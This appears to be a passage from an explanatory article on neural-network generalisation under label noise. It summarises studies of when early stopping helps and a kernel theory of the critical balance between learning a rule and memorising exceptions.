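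Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied noisy numerical targets that depend on a single hidden direction in the input. Their fully connected network has m hidden units, trains with square loss and starts with small output weights. The number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Training has three phases:

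- In a time that does not depend on m, the network finds the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together.
- Until a time of order m, training error falls slowly while test error hardly changes.
- After that, the output weights grow large enough to fit the noise. Training error falls to zero, test error rises, and the network loses its alignment with the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

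They conclude that training until the network fits the noise is generally worse than stopping earlier. Overfitting starts later in larger networks, so a wide network trained for a fixed time may never reach the third phase. Their analysis uses an approximation from statistical physics, which matched simulations of real two-layer networks. They prove directly that the gap between training and test error stays small at first, for a time that grows with m.

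Both 2025 analyses concern networks with one hidden layer, so neither shows that a deep network must get worse as it fits wrong labels.

### Deep networks that do best after memorising

In October 2026, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reported in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* that large, deep networks gained almost nothing from early stopping in their experiments. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 correctly labelled cats, 2,800 correctly labelled dogs, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The test set had 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

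An automobile has no correct label in this task, so a network can fit its label reliably only by memorising it. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plotted the share of automobiles whose labels the network had not fitted against its test error, to see whether predictions on cats and dogs got worse as the network memorised the automobiles.

The experiments covered six kinds of network: a convolutional network with fixed random features and a trainable output layer, trainable convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 or 100 trainable parameters per training image. The trainable networks used square loss, a constant learning rate and no augmentation or weight decay, and ran for 1,500 epochs. The results are averages over about 30 runs.

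With fixed features, and in the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as the network fitted the automobiles' labels. The larger and deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label, and their test error rose little afterwards. These networks had interpolated the labels in the sense that they classified every training image as labelled, but their square loss was still above zero.

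Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then used a training procedure closer to ordinary practice, with cross-entropy and random crops and flips. They trained five networks, including MobileNetV2, a convolutional network designed to need little computation. Each network had about 2.7 million parameters and was trained on 6,144 images in the same proportions. The learning rate rose for five epochs, fell gradually until epoch 400 and then stayed constant, and most runs lasted 2,000 epochs. All five networks fitted every automobile, and their test error levelled off close to its lowest value even as the cross-entropy loss continued to fall.

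Automobiles are an easy test because they don't look like the cats and dogs in the test set. Rolnick and colleagues found that random labels do less harm on images from a different dataset. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated both experiments with random labels on some of the cat and dog images. Half of these labels were correct by chance, so about 10 per cent of all the training labels were wrong.

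| Images with random labels | Training | Test error after the large, deep networks had fitted the random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 automobiles | Square loss, no augmentation | Little increase |
| 1,228 automobiles | Cross-entropy, augmentation | Close to its lowest value |
| 1,400 cats and dogs | Square loss, no augmentation | Visible increase in some architectures |
| 1,228 cats and dogs | Cross-entropy, augmentation | Close to its lowest value |

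The last row is the strongest evidence. If the networks had copied the label of the most similar training image, that alone would have made about 10 per cent of their predictions wrong, and stopping before memorisation would have clearly helped. In the square-loss runs, the deeper networks of the two larger sizes still reached their lowest average test error after fitting every random label, but in some of them the error then rose noticeably.

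### Changes to the noise, data and optimiser

In further runs, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained a residual network with random labels on automobiles, varying one factor at a time under both training procedures. They varied the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 images, the batch size from 128 to 1,024 and the share of random labels from 0 to 80 per cent. In every condition, the network fitted all the random labels and its test error stayed close to its lowest value until the end of the run.

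That lowest value varied a good deal, partly because a larger share of random labels left fewer correct ones. With 80 per cent random labels, only about 1,230 of the 6,144 training images were correctly labelled cats and dogs. The network's final error could therefore be high even when stopping earlier would hardly have lowered it.

They also varied the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser, including Adam and gradient descent without momentum. For each run they measured how far the final test error was above the lowest recorded, and this gap was smaller in the larger, deeper networks. The measure tends to exaggerate the benefit of early stopping, because it cannot be negative and chance fluctuations make it positive even when stopping has no real benefit.

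### The balance between a rule and its exceptions

To find out when fitting random labels can be the best choice, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed kernel methods. A kernel method compares a new input x with every training input, using a fixed similarity function k, and predicts from the weighted sum

f(x) = u_1 k(x_1, x) + … + u_n k(x_n, x).

Training adjusts the weights u but not the similarity function, so the method cannot learn new features. It uses square loss and, if training continues indefinitely, fits every label exactly.

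The data come from a model that *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) introduced to study learning and memorisation together. Each input is a random vector with d dimensions and length √d, and each label is +1 or −1. A share 1 − ε of the labels follow a linear rule, and the rest are coin flips. Half of the coin flips agree with the rule, so the noise rate is ε/2.

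The similarity of two inputs x and x′ depends only on x·x′/d, which is 1 if they are the same and close to 0 if they are different random vectors. With many dimensions, the kernel behaves like the sum of two parts:

- The first part is proportional to x·x′/d. Training and test inputs share it, so it can learn the rule.
- The second part matters only when an input is compared with itself. It can store an exception to the rule, and contributes nothing directly to predictions on new inputs.

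Let b be the strength of the storing part divided by the strength of the rule-learning part. Whether early stopping helps depends on how b compares with a critical value,

b_c = (1 − a²)/a², with a = (1 − ε)√(2/π).

Here a is the correlation between the training labels and the rule's score before it is reduced to +1 or −1. The linear score can account for a share a² of the variation in the labels, leaving 1 − a² unexplained. If ε is 0.2, a is about 0.638 and a² about 0.407, so b_c is 0.593/0.407, or about 1.45.

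| Random labels (ε) | Labels that break the rule | Critical balance b_c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.45 |
| 40% | 20% | 3.36 |
| 80% | 40% | 38.3 |

Early stopping helps only when b is below the critical value. Otherwise, test error falls throughout training and is lowest when the method has fitted every label. The critical value depends only on the share of random labels, not on the amount of data or the size of the initial weights.

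### Why the critical balance works

The training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let s measure the variation in a given direction. After training for time t, the rule's contribution in that direction is multiplied by

F(s) = s(1 − exp(−t(s + b)))/(s + b).

Time is measured in units that absorb the strength of the rule-learning part. Multiplying the prediction by a positive constant does not change its sign, so only the relative sizes of F matter. F is best when it is proportional to s/(s + b_c), which gives more weight to directions with more variation because the rule can be estimated more reliably from the data there.

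When 20 per cent of the labels are random, the best ratio between the weights of two directions with s = 4 and s = 0.1 is about 11.4.

| Balance b | Ratio at the start | Ratio at the end | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 5.3 | Helps |
| 1.45 | 40 | 11.4 | Does not help |
| 5 | 40 | 22.7 | Does not help |

With b = 0.5, the ratio passes its best value during training, and the direction with little variation then gets too much weight. With b = 5, the ratio never reaches its best value, so more training always helps, but the final error is higher than at the critical balance. With b = 1.45, the ratio reaches its best value at the end of training.

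Real data have many directions, and no single stopping time gives all of them the best proportions. A kernel at the critical balance, trained until it fits every label, therefore has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family, no matter when the other kernel's training stops. Adding a penalty on large weights lets a kernel below the critical balance match this error, but that kernel then no longer fits the labels exactly.

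The benefit of stopping early can be small. For a kernel with b of about 1.89, stopping early helps when more than 26.3 per cent of the labels are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped the benefit for this kernel and marked levels from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. In simulations with different settings, test error rose substantially late in training.

They also trained kernel methods on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, using correctly labelled cats and dogs and randomly labelled automobiles. The kernels differed in how quickly similarity fell with distance. Some had a clear best stopping time, while others showed little or no late increase in test error. As the theory predicts, the kernels without a late increase did not always have the lowest error.

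The proof covers only square loss and fixed features, and it assumes that the rule has no special relation to the directions in which the inputs vary most. This last assumption may well be false for photographs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that deep networks learn the critical balance, and they say it is an open question how networks come to behave similarly. The theory shows that a model can fit many random labels and still reach the best test error, but it does not yet explain the deep-network results.

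### Differences from the ten-class experiments

Test accuracy fell during memorisation in most of the ten-class experiments, including those by Li, Socher and Hoi. Their networks were deep, so depth alone does not make early stopping unnecessary. Their training set, CIFAR-10, was also much larger than the one in the cat-and-dog experiments.

| Difference | Ten-class experiments | Tested by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová |
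|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 | No, always 2 |
| Training images | 50,000 in CIFAR-10 | 1,536 to 9,216 |
| Noise rate | Often 40% or more | Up to 80% random labels on automobiles, but only 20% on cats and dogs |
| Augmentation | Varies | Yes, but combined with a change of loss and schedule |
| Learning-rate schedule | Varies | Yes, but combined with a change of loss and augmentation |

Augmentation and the learning-rate schedule are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the large, deep networks kept their accuracy under both training procedures when the random labels were on automobiles. Augmentation and the schedule may matter more when the random labels are on cats and dogs, where error visibly increased late in training only in the square-loss runs without augmentation.

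The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation either, because test accuracy also fell when Lin and Bradic trained on cats and dogs alone, with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiment with random labels on cats and dogs, only about 10 per cent were wrong. This difference in noise rate is an obvious possible explanation, but the two studies also used different networks and training settings.

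The runs with 80 per cent random labels do not rule this out, because only images of automobiles had random labels. Even a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would usually match a new cat with a correctly labelled cat or dog, and seldom with an automobile. We can therefore infer little from these runs about what happens when many of the cats are labelled "dog".

The kernel theory also suggests that the benefit of early stopping depends on the noise rate. For a kernel with b = 5, early stopping helps only when more than about 49 per cent of the labels are random. A deep network might have a similar threshold, but its features change during training, and the theory cannot predict where the threshold would be.

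Two experiments would separate these explanations. In one, the share of random labels on the cats and dogs would rise well above 20 per cent. In the other, the same networks would train on all ten classes with the same augmentation, schedule, number of images and noise rate. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová ran neither experiment, so their results show that early stopping is sometimes unnecessary, but not how much label noise a deep network can fit before early stopping becomes worthwhile.
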